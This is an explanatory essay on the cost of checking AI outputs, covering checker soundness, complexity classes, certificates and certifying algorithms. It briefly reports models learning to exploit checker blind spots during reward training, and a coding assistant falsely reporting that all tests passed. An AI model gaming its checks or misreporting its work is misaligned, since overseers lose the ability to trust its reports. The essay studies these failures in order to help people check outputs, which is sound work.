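# How cheaply the truth of AI outputs can be checked

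## What it means to check an answer, and what a check costs

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes generate false statements when answering questions. Anyone who wants to rely on an answer has to check it or find out whether somebody else did. An assistant can write an answer in seconds, but the time it takes to check that answer depends mostly on the claims in it.

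The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives examples of how hard answers are to check compared with how hard they are to produce. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Following someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing a new one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. A claim that a new diet is healthy takes years to test but only a moment to make. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds the common office task of pulling one number out of a table in each of a million PDF files. To check one of the model's numbers, a person has to open the file and find the number again.

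Most answers mix claims from different parts of that range. Suppose an assistant returns these six in a single reply:

- 8051 = 83 × 97.
- No route through these 12 cities is shorter than the one shown.
- A theorem, with a formal proof attached (a proof in a language whose every step a program can check).
- A research finding, with a citation.
- The year in which a certain person was born, with no source.
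- A forecast of what will happen within five years.

All six answers are written in the same assured prose, so the reader can't tell from the wording that the multiplication takes ten seconds to check and the forecast takes five years.

### Terms

A *claim* is a single statement in an output that can be true or false independently of the rest. A reply that states "8051 = 83 × 97" and gives someone's birth year makes at least two claims, since the arithmetic may be right and the year wrong. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who has time to check only a small fraction of the claims in a generated text and must still decide whether to publish all of it. If the number of checks stays fixed, finding no errors is weaker evidence for a longer text, and it is especially weak when errors are sparse.

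The *checker*, or *verifier*, accepts or rejects the claim. It may be a person with a calculator, a program or another model. The *prover*, here the assistant, supplies the claim and any material meant to establish it. The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power. A *certificate* is extra material that lets the checker confirm a claim quickly. If the assistant had said only that 8051 is not a prime number, the factors 83 and 97 would be a certificate, because multiplying them is much easier than finding them.

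A check is *sound* if it rejects false claims, either always or with a stated probability. Multiplying 83 by 97 in full is a sound check, but looking only at the last digit is not, because 3 × 7 ends in 1 and the check would therefore accept the false claim "8061 = 83 × 97". *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in a biology task, where a proposed reading frame (a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein) may satisfy several conditions that are quick to check and fail only on a longer scan.

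A check is *complete* if it accepts true claims that come with proper support. A program that compares answers character by character is incomplete, because it rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". The problem is common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

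The *false acceptance rate* is the share of false claims that a checker accepts. If a checker receives 100 false birth years and accepts 8, its rate is 8 percent. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines its "false-positive rate" the same way, with only the incorrect answers in the denominator. The share of accepted claims that are false is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the claims received are false. Suppose this checker also accepts every true birth year, and it receives 1,000 years. If 100 of them are false, 8 of the 908 accepted years are wrong, or under 1 percent. If 900 are false, 72 of the 172 accepted years are wrong, or about 42 percent.

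A person with limited time to check an answer has to trade soundness against completeness. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe an organiser whose assistant claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all *J* requirements the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, each random check has a probability of at least 1/*J* of exposing it.

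Suppose a schedule has 50 requirements and breaks one of them. If the organiser checks ten requirements at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of missing the conflict is 82 percent. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes 149 random checks. The number exceeds 50 because of the repeats, so an organiser with time for 50 checks should go down the list instead. Now suppose the organiser also misreads a good entry as a conflict once in a hundred checks. A flawless schedule would then pass all 149 checks only 22 percent of the time.

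The bound of 1/*J* holds however cleverly the assistant answers, because the assistant controls neither the draw nor the records. Zhang and colleagues contrast this bound with the evidence for model-based checkers, which is usually an average over many tasks and can hide a systematic weakness. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that a model acting as checker may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones near the limit of its competence.

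Some authors use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a page from a project on automated theorem proving, calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if every fault it reports is real.

### Four questions about one claim

People who check answers often confuse whether a claim is true with whether a source *supports* it. A source supports a claim if the source's text, read fairly, establishes the claim. A mistaken source can therefore support a false claim, and a birth year can be correct even though the cited page never mentions it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, built an evaluation of support alone, called Attributable to Identified Sources.

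A source can exist without supporting the claim that cites it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations that lead nowhere from citations to real pages that do not contain the claimed content. Clicking the link detects only the first kind. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports from 14 language models and found that the links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest dimension for every provider. A reader who only opens the link and sees that the page is on the right topic has not checked whether the page supports the claim or whether the claim is true.

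*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defines a model as *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of its answers at 70 percent confidence are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets about three in ten of those answers wrong, and its confidence doesn't show which ones. Actual models do worse. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research that found confidence only imperfectly aligned with correctness. This may be partly because many estimates of confidence start from the model's uncertainty about its own output, which, according to *Truth in Contrast* (2026), need not match the facts.

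"Calibration" also has a second meaning that doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures "faithful calibration", which is one minus the average gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and how confident the model is internally. A model that is 95 percent confident in a wrong birth year, and states it with matching firmness, gets a nearly perfect score.

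An answer can also include a claim that a computation took place. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" when the log of the run records two failures. Similarly, the assistant in the sample reply might add that it compared every possible route through the 12 cities. That claim needs its own check, because the assistant could have guessed the shortest route without comparing them all, or compared them all and still chosen the wrong one because of a bug in the program or an error in the distance table. Asking the assistant how it reached the result does not help much because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model's explanation may not describe how the model produced the answer. A log that the assistant could not edit is much better evidence.

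### What a check costs, and who pays

When a machine does the checking, whoever runs the system bears the cost in money and computer time. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured this for coding agents, programs in which a model edits and runs code over many steps. Having the same model check every step raised the total cost to 3.0 to 3.9 times that of an unchecked run. Using a small model on local hardware for the checks lowered this to 2.1 to 2.3 times. The gap can be much larger in fact-checking. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that verifying a misleading article with an automated fact-checking agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. The writer and the checker are usually different parties in such cases, so the writer, whose costs are low, has no reason to economise.

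Human minutes are harder to measure. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, breaks down what a reader of a scientific paper has to do:

- identify the central claims and find the evidence for each;
- recover the assumptions, including the unstated ones;
- test whether the evidence really supports the claims and whether the methods suit the question;
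- keep track of the limitations and contradictions that qualify the result.

An author works out the structure of a paper's argument once, but every careful reader has to spend time reconstructing it from the prose. If a model wrote the paper, there may have been no worked-out structure to reconstruct.

The person who spends those minutes is often not the one who saved time by using the model. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, argues that poorly checked AI output moves work onto judges, teachers, reviewers, managers and clients, who must correct it or send it back. A productivity figure that counts only the first user's time leaves out this work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models what happens as the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of checking the result, which scarce expertise and slow feedback keep high. It concludes that firms release the output unchecked and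 hidden risks build up.

Delay is separate from expense, because spending more money does not always shorten it. A publisher can check birth years faster by hiring more people, but nobody can pay to find out this afternoon how a five-year forecast turns out. Anyone who has to act in the meantime must do so without knowing whether the forecast is right.

The remaining work is preparation, which means putting a claim into a form that is easy to check. Somebody has to write the answer key before a teacher can mark a mathematics test in seconds, and the test cases before a computer can try out a program. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with the paper, a graph that records which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into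 a checkable form while keeping the answer the same.

Preparing an answer to be checked can take most of the work. In verified computation, where a computer proves to a client that it ran a program correctly, *State of the Art Report* (2023) lists four main demands: the verifier's running time, the prover's running time, the number of places in the proof that the verifier must read, and the work of rewriting the program as a circuit, the form that the proof system needs. The verifier does only part of this work. The preparation can make checking much easier for everyone who later relies on the answer. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026 was about 17 million lines long, and other people certified it in a day.

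### Random errors and selected errors

Two checkers with the same false acceptance rate can deserve very different levels of trust. A proofreader who misses one typo in twenty, with no pattern, makes random errors. A spell-checker that never flags "form" where the writer meant "from" makes systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi define an error as random if, given whether the answer is right or wrong, it does not depend on the question or on anything else about the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. A prover can learn to produce answers with the property that triggers a systematic error, but it cannot target random errors this way.

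Models learn this without any intent to deceive, because checkers help to train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to train models to reason, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely, including any the program wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi report experiments that separate the two kinds of error. In one, they reversed the marks on 40 percent of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent with correct marks. In another, on arithmetic tasks, they gave the checker a single flaw, a certain word that made it accept an answer, and accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

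The contrast is less sharp than it appears from those numbers. A different model collapsed when the experimenters reversed the marks on only 30 percent of the questions, while a blind spot that worked half the time did not cause a collapse, because the model did not learn to use it. Still, whether the model could find and trigger the error explains most of the conflicting results in the survey.

Selection also happens without training, when a user has the assistant retry until an answer passes. If a checker accepts 1 percent of false answers at random, the chance that at least one of 100 false answers passes is 63 percent, and the user sees the first that does. A blind spot is worse than random error because it favours the same kind of bad answer each time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations whose true quality is known.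 A checker that could not detect padding chose wrongly in about 21 percent of pairs, because it favoured explanations that cite everything over ones that cite the relevant evidence. A checker that looked only at the final decision did no better than chance.

A checker's false acceptance rate can therefore change with the false claims it is given. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker, working without an answer key, that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first but only 17 percent once the model writing the answers had become stronger. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports a false acceptance rate of zero, but limits that result to the cases its tests generated. Checking by full multiplication is unaffected by how wrong answers are selected, because it is sound for every input. It rejects any wrong product of 83 and 97, no matter who proposes it or how many attempts came before.

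## Sorting claims by whether a short proof of them can exist

Multiplying 83 by 97 settles the claim "8051 = 83 × 97". No such calculation can confirm a birth year, and the obvious way to confirm that a route through 12 cities is the shortest is to measure every route. It therefore helps to ask what would count as a certificate, or checkable proof, of a claim before choosing how to check it. A certificate may be a single number or a 200-terabyte file, and some claims have none.

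Complexity theory, the study of how much computing work problems need, sorts yes/no questions along these lines. It measures work against *n*, the written length of the question. A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ eventually grow much faster, since doubling *n* squares 2ⁿ but only multiplies *n*³ by eight.

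### Claims with short certificates

The class *P* contains the yes/no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. The class *NP* contains those whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time with the help of a short certificate. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a checker V(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input and *w* the proposed certificate, that runs in time polynomial in the length of *x* and meets two conditions:

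- if the answer for *x* is yes, V accepts at least one *w* of polynomial length;
- if the answer is no, V rejects every *w*.

The first condition is completeness and the second is soundness. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer alone can ignore *w*. An acceptance by V proves the claim, but a rejection only rules out that particular *w*. If someone offers 81 as a factor of 8051, the checker divides, finds a remainder and rejects it, but 8051 may still have other factors.

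For the question "does 8051 have a factor between 1 and itself?", the number 83 is a certificate, and one division checks it. Somebody without the certificate could try the prime numbers in order and would reach 83 at the 23rd attempt. That is no great hardship, but the two tasks grow at very different rates. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Recovering them by trial division means working through candidates up to about 10³⁰⁰. Better methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. (Deciding *whether* a number is prime is easier. Programs can do that in polynomial time without finding any factors.)

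The standard example of an NP problem comes from logic. A formula in this setting is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and it is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values meets all the conditions. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, use this small example with four variables:

1. a or b or not-c
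2. not-a or not-b or c
3. b or c or not-d
4. not-b or not-c or d
5. a or c or d
6. not-a or not-c or not-d
7. not-a or b or d
8. a or not-b or not-d

The assignment "a false, the other three true" meets the first seven conditions, and a reader can confirm this by going down the list once. It fails the eighth, as does every other assignment that meets the first seven, so the full list is unsatisfiable. With four variables there are only 16 assignments to try, but with *n* variables there are 2ⁿ. For 100 variables, a computer testing a billion assignments per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one proposed assignment would still take a single pass through the list.

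Satisfiability matters well beyond logic because every problem in NP can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem of polynomial size. A polynomial-time method for satisfiability would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Solvers rarely try all 2ⁿ assignments, but how much they could save in the worst case is now in dispute. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, the version with at most three variables per condition, has no *subexponential* method, meaning one whose running time eventually falls below every exponential function of *n*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published what it presents as a counterexample. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a machine check covers a slightly slower running time than the paper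 claims, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* describes both algorithms as theoretical and says they will not lead to faster software. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) listed the outside review as still pending on 7 November. Even if the claim holds, the new running time is not polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

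OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs of 23 November 2026 also leave open whether P equals NP. They concern Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It deals with which polynomials a computer can evaluate using few additions and multiplications. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* notes that the conjecture does not imply P ≠ NP, but reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

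### Claims that nothing exists, or that nothing is better

A shorter route would disprove the claim "No route through these 12 cities is shorter than the one shown." But the route shown doesn't prove the claim, because it establishes only its own length. The question "Is this route the shortest?" belongs to the class *coNP*, which contains the yes/no questions whose "no" answers have short certificates.

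Twelve cities are few enough that the checker doesn't need a certificate. If the route is a round trip, there are 11!/2 = 19,958,400 routes to compare, which a computer can do in seconds. For 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ routes, and comparing them all at a billion per second would take about 140 trillion years. Better methods solve 30 cities easily, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every map.

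A simple bound can sometimes prove that a route is the shortest possible round trip. A round trip uses two roads at each city, and each road joins two cities, so no round trip can be shorter than half the total length of the two shortest roads at every city. If this bound is 480 km and the assistant's route is also 480 km, the route is optimal and the proof fits on one page. If the route is 510 km, the checker knows only that it is at most 6.3 percent longer than the best one. That may be good enough for a delivery firm, but it doesn't prove that the route is optimal. Serious route solvers use stronger bounds and split the problem into cases until the bounds rule out a shorter route in every case. The list of cases then serves as a certificate, but nobody has shown that it can always be kept short.

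A negative claim can also have a short certificate. Suppose the assistant says that 8051 has no factor between 1 and 83. The factorisation 83 × 97, with a quick test that both numbers are prime, proves this, because every factor of 8051 must be a product of some of those primes.

All coNP claims have such certificates if and only if NP equals coNP. If the classes were equal, every true claim that a route is the shortest would have a proof of polynomial length, though finding it might still be infeasible. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ. Proving that they differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, every NP question would have a polynomial-time program that could check "no" answers as easily as "yes" answers.

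Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow restated the question in terms of proofs in 1979. They defined a proof system for propositional logic, in effect, as any sound and complete polynomial-time checker of proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable. Some system of this kind gives every unsatisfiable formula a proof of polynomial length if, and only if, NP = coNP. (They worked with formulas that are always true, but a formula is always true exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.)

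People who test satisfiability solvers run into this asymmetry. To produce a satisfiable test formula, an engineer can pick an assignment first and then write conditions that it meets. The solver's answer is then easy to mark. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, prove that planting a certificate in this way is, in a sense, the only route to efficient generation, and that any set a polynomial-time generator can cover lies in NP. A generator that covered all unsatisfiable formulas would put them in NP too, which would make NP equal to coNP. (The paper's introduction gives the condition as P = NP, but the argument yields the weaker condition NP = coNP.)

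### How long a proof of impossibility can get

*Resolution* is a simple proof system for showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. Each step takes two conditions, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines the remaining parts into a new condition. In the eight-condition example, conditions 1 and 5 give "a or b or d", because condition 1 requires a or b when c is true, and condition 5 requires a or d when c is false. Combining this with condition 7 gives "b or d". Thirteen such steps are enough to reach a contradiction, and a program can check each one by reading two lines.

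Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs must sometimes be very long. His example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. A person sees this at once by counting, but resolution has no way to count. When the principle is written as a formula with one variable for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole, the length of its shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with *n*.

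The obstacle is specific to the proof system. *Extended resolution* also lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, and in 1976 Cook had already used it to find polynomial-length pigeonhole proofs. So anyone who says a claim has no short proof needs to specify the proof system. Heule and colleagues used DRAT, a modern format that is as powerful as extended resolution up to polynomial differences in length. Their DRAT proof for the eight-condition formula adds only three lines, the last of which is the contradiction.

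The proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem is long even in the DRAT format. The problem is whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c². For 7,824 the answer is yes, and a program can check a suitable division in a second. For 7,825 the answer is no. The proof gives each number that occurs in a triple a variable recording its group, and sets two conditions for every triple, that at least one member is in the first group and at least one is in the second. This produces 18,944 conditions on 6,494 variables, which fit in less than half a megabyte. The theorem is true if no assignment of the variables satisfies every condition.

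They first simplified the formula and split the problem into a million cases. A solver then refuted each case and recorded how. The complete proof also has to show that the simplification was valid and that the million cases cover every possibility. It takes up almost 200 terabytes, hundreds of millions of times the size of the formula.

Solving took about 35,000 hours of processor time (around two days on 800 cores working in parallel), and checking took about 16,000. Even after compression the proof was 14 terabytes, so the team instead published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases, which is small enough to download. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours. With checking included, the total is about 29,000 hours, a large part of the time that solving took.

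A checker program may contain a bug. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the exercise with a checker whose own correctness had a formal proof. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor days, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The converted files took up 389 terabytes. Checking took about five times as much processor time as solving, whereas people usually expect a certificate to be faster to check than to produce. The result also depends on whether the formula correctly expresses the original question about numbers. Heule and colleagues produced the formula with a 19-line C program, which is short enough for a person to read.

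Checking a proof is still easy in the sense that a DRAT checker's running time grows at most with the cube of the length of its input. But when the proof is hundreds of millions of times longer than the claim, quick checks of each line can add up to years of processor time.

### Programs that stop, and programs that never do

Some claims have no certificate, not even an enormous one. The claim that a program will eventually stop does have one. If an assistant makes this claim about a program it wrote, a number of steps, *k*, can serve as a witness, because a checker can run the program for *k* steps and see whether it has stopped. The check is sound, but it may not be short in the sense of NP, because a tiny program can run for an astronomically long time before it stops.

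Now suppose the assistant states that the program never stops. Running it, even for a thousand years, does not prove this. No sound checker can have a finite certificate to accept for every program that never stops. If one could, we could find out whether any given program stops by running it on one computer while a second computer tries every possible certificate in order of length. Eventually, either the program would stop or the checker would accept a certificate. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every program stops.

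Turing's theorem rules out a scheme that covers every program, but many individual programs have easy proofs. Yu and colleagues give the example of a loop that starts at 0, adds 4 each time, and stops when it reaches 19. It never stops, because the total is always a multiple of 4, even after the computer's counter overflows and restarts from zero. That fact is an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and remains true after every step, and a checker can confirm it by looking at the first line and one pass through the loop. An assistant that claims a server process will never stop by itself could offer such an invariant. Without one, watching the server for a week shows only whether it stopped that week.

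The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of internal states, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually stop or repeat a state. But a computer with a gigabyte of memory has more than 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so waiting for a repeat is useless as a general check.

Mathematical proofs are similar. If a statement has a formal proof, that proof is a certificate that a program can check, as proof assistants do (described in a later section). But the shortest proof can be arbitrarily long, and no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard language of mathematical reasoning), whether a proof exists.

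Deciding whether a statement has a proof becomes an NP problem when the proof is limited to at most *n* symbols. The proof itself is the certificate, and a checker can read it in time polynomial in *n*. The value of *n*, not just its number of digits, has to count towards the input size, since a proof of 1,000,000 symbols is far longer than the seven digits needed to write that limit.

Kurt Gödel raised this problem in a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He considered a machine that decides, for any formula F and any *n*, whether F has a proof of length *n*. He wrote φ(*n*) for the number of steps the machine needs on the worst formula, and asked how quickly φ(*n*) must grow for the best possible machine. Trying every string is infeasible, since 20 symbols can form about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100. Gödel observed that if φ(*n*) grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², machines could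 take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. The letter came to light only in the late 1980s. In *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, Urquhart (2010) describes its question as arguably the first formulation of P versus NP.

The problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. If an assistant supplies a 500-line proof, a person can check it directly. But the claim that no proof is shorter than 500 lines is a coNP claim, and failing to find a shorter proof doesn't establish it.

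### Asking for the certificate along with the answer

A programmer can often design a program to produce a certificate along with its answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call an algorithm *certifying* if it takes an input *x* and returns both an answer *y* and a witness *w*. A separate checker examines all three. If the checker accepts, the user knows that this answer is correct, even if the program has bugs.

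The greatest common divisor of two numbers is a good case, because it involves a claim that nothing is larger. Suppose a program reports that 97 is the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633. Two divisions show that 97 divides both, but a larger number might as well. A certifying version also returns the coefficients −15 and 14, for which

14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97.

Any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore divides 97, so no common divisor can be larger than 97. A small extension of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor also produces the coefficients.

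McConnell and colleagues consider maximum matching a more typical case, since the algorithm is complicated and the check is easy. Suppose 12 people need to work in pairs, only some pairs are compatible, and a program finds five pairs, leaving two people over. The program can prove that a sixth pair is impossible by giving each person a label. In an example from McConnell and colleagues, four people have the label 1, three have the label 2 and the rest have 0. The checker confirms that every compatible pair includes a person labelled 1 or joins two people labelled 2. At most four pairs can include a person labelled 1, since each person can be in only one pair, and the three people labelled 2 can form at most one pair among themselves, so five pairs is the maximum.

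As with the route through 12 cities, the claim is that no better solution exists. But for matching, Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that a suitable set of labels (sometimes with further numbers above 2) always exists, and he gave an efficient way to find it. The person checking the pairs can rely on the argument in the previous paragraph without knowing his proof.

The case for certificates grew partly out of a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms. In 1991 its developers added a program to test whether a network is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the developers' code contained a mistake that took them days to find.

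LEDA's program at first supplied an embedding with the answer "planar", which let the user check it, but gave nothing to support the answer "non-planar". A certificate was possible for that answer too, because Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar network contains one of two small forbidden patterns. The developers' first program to find the pattern took time proportional to the square of the network's size, and they later replaced it with one that took time proportional to the size.

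The checker has to reject a correct answer if the program returns it with a faulty witness. Users must also understand why the witness proves the answer, or they are just trusting the checker instead of the original program. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms and prove that every deterministic program has a certifying version in a weak sense. But their general construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct. For many problems, finding a convenient certificate still takes ingenuity.

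A user can apply the same idea to an assistant by asking for a witness in the original request. For example, "Find the greatest common divisor and give the two coefficients" takes the assistant hardly more work than finding the divisor alone. It is harder to find the shortest route and also give a lower bound on the length of every route, but even if the bound is less than the length of the route found, the user can see from the gap how much improvement could remain.

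The table's entries for birth years and forecasts concern facts about the world, so the checker needs evidence from outside the calculation.

| Claim | What would count as a certificate | Cost of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 8051 has a factor between 1 and itself | The factor 83 | One division |
| A formula is satisfiable | One assignment that meets every condition | One pass through the formula |
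| 97 is the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633 | The coefficients −15 and 14 | Two divisions, two multiplications and a subtraction |
| No larger set of pairs is possible | A label for each person | One pass through the people and the workable pairs |
| No route through the cities is shorter | A matching lower bound, if one turns up; no short certificate known in general | Seconds for 12 cities by comparing all routes; no polynomial method known for all maps |
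| A formula is unsatisfiable | A refutation, possibly of exponential length | Polynomial in the refutation's length; about 16,000 processor hours for the Pythagorean triples proof |
| A statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols | The proof | Polynomial in *n* |
| A program stops | The number of steps it takes | Running it for that many steps, with no limit known in advance |
| A program never stops | An invariant in some cases; nothing that works for all programs | Often small, if somebody has found an invariant |
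| A person was born in a certain year | No mathematical certificate; a reliable record is evidence | Finding and reading the record |
| An event will happen within five years | None yet | Waiting up to five years |

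## What complexity theorems do and do not tell a checker

NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, given a certificate. This makes it circular to argue from complexity theory that, because checking an answer is easier than finding it, people can quickly check AI outputs they could never have produced. The argument does hold for some outputs, such as the factor 83 of 8051. If P ≠ NP, then some problems with quick checks are slow to solve, but this does not give a quick check to any problem that lacked one.

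Anyone applying the argument to an AI output must therefore first show that the claim belongs to a problem in NP. Even then, several gaps remain between the theorem and the claim.

### From a theorem to a single claim

Complexity classes such as P and NP sort problems that have infinitely many possible inputs. A single yes/no question is trivial by this standard, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly. One of those programs gave the right answer to whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody could show which one. The theory of P and NP does not measure how hard it is to find that out.

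The theorems also concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for satisfiability gets some formulas wrong or leaves them undecided, but the formula a checker faces may not be one of them. Similarly, no known method finds the shortest route quickly on every map, but a checker can settle the claim about 12 cities in seconds by comparing all the routes.

A checker's growth rate can be a misleading guide to whether it is fast enough to use. A checker that needs *n*³ steps takes 10¹⁸ steps on an input of a million symbols, or about 32 years at a billion steps per second. An exponential method that needs 1.01ⁿ steps takes only about 21,000 steps when *n* is 1,000, while *n*³ is already a billion. The exponential method is impractical by *n* = 10,000, but this doesn't affect users whose inputs never get that long.

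A certificate can exist without the model having it. An assistant that ran a primality test on a 600-digit number could correctly report that the number is not prime, but it could not supply a factor, because such tests do not find one. The checker can then run the same test. In other cases the assistant may have guessed, and the existence of a certificate somewhere among 10³⁰⁰ candidates does not help the checker.

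All of this assumes that somebody has written the question down formally. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of choosing the best fridge according to his own long-term values. He cannot write a program that tests whether a fridge is the best one, even if the program could simulate him in full detail, because neither what he says he wants nor what he buys is the same as what he values. If an AI gave him a formal proof that one fridge was best, he could check the steps but would not know whether the assumptions about his values were right.

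Wentworth concludes that most real problems lie outside NP. One reply to him is that "outside NP" is the wrong description. Counting all the assignments that satisfy a formula probably lies outside NP, yet anyone can describe a slow program that does it: try every assignment and keep a tally. Nobody can describe any program, fast or slow, that picks the fridge. If somebody could write a quick scoring function for fridges, the problem would be in P, since a shop stocks few enough models to score them all. The reply seems right, and it makes the argument from complexity theory weaker still, because the theory does not rank such questions at all. (A formal question can also differ from the one the user meant to ask, which a later section covers.)

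### What P = NP would not reveal

If P equals NP and somebody publishes a program fast enough to exploit it, the program could find factors, shortest routes and any formal proof of reasonable length, but no amount of speed would let it settle a question that the surviving evidence leaves open. For example, if a parish register burned before anyone copied it, every surviving document about a woman might fit a birth year of either 1871 or 1872. The program would receive the same documents whichever year was right, so it would return the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

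Missing records can make a claim impossible to check even when the event is recent and the people involved are available. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if all the parts do. If the product fails, the worker who made one connector may be unable to tell whether it was good, because nobody collected the measurements that would isolate the fault.

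Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts a number on missing information. Let X be everything the model can see and Y the correct output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at X, measured in bits, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that X removes. The "reliability ceiling" is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Suppose a birth year could be any of 16 years with equal probability, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and the surviving documents narrow it down to four equally likely years, which leaves 2 bits. The documents supply 2 of the 4 bits, so R* is 0.5. No model, however big, can recover a larger share from those documents, because processing a document cannot add information that the document lacks. R* is different from the success rate, since the best possible guess in this example is right one time in four.

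Majumdar uses the ceiling to sort tasks. In a "fully verifiable" task, such as arithmetic, the input determines the output. In an "ideally verifiable" task, such as a factual question that a database could settle, the output depends on information that the input lacks but somebody could supply. In an "unverifiable" task, such as creative writing, the output depends on tastes that differ between readers. In an appendix, Majumdar matches these categories to P, NP (with the missing information as the certificate) and problems without efficient verifiers, but says the match is not a formal equivalence, since an input can determine an output that no program can compute in a reasonable time.

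A map contains all the information needed to tell whether a route is the shortest, so the task counts as fully verifiable, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method or a short certificate for checking this in general. The burned register does not fit any of the categories well, because the woman's birth year is a matter of fact that nobody can supply. A checker has to ask separately whether the information exists and how much work it takes to use.

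### The dispute over checking in general

Wentworth has also disputed the general claim that checking is easier than generating. His main example is programs that stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough, but Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

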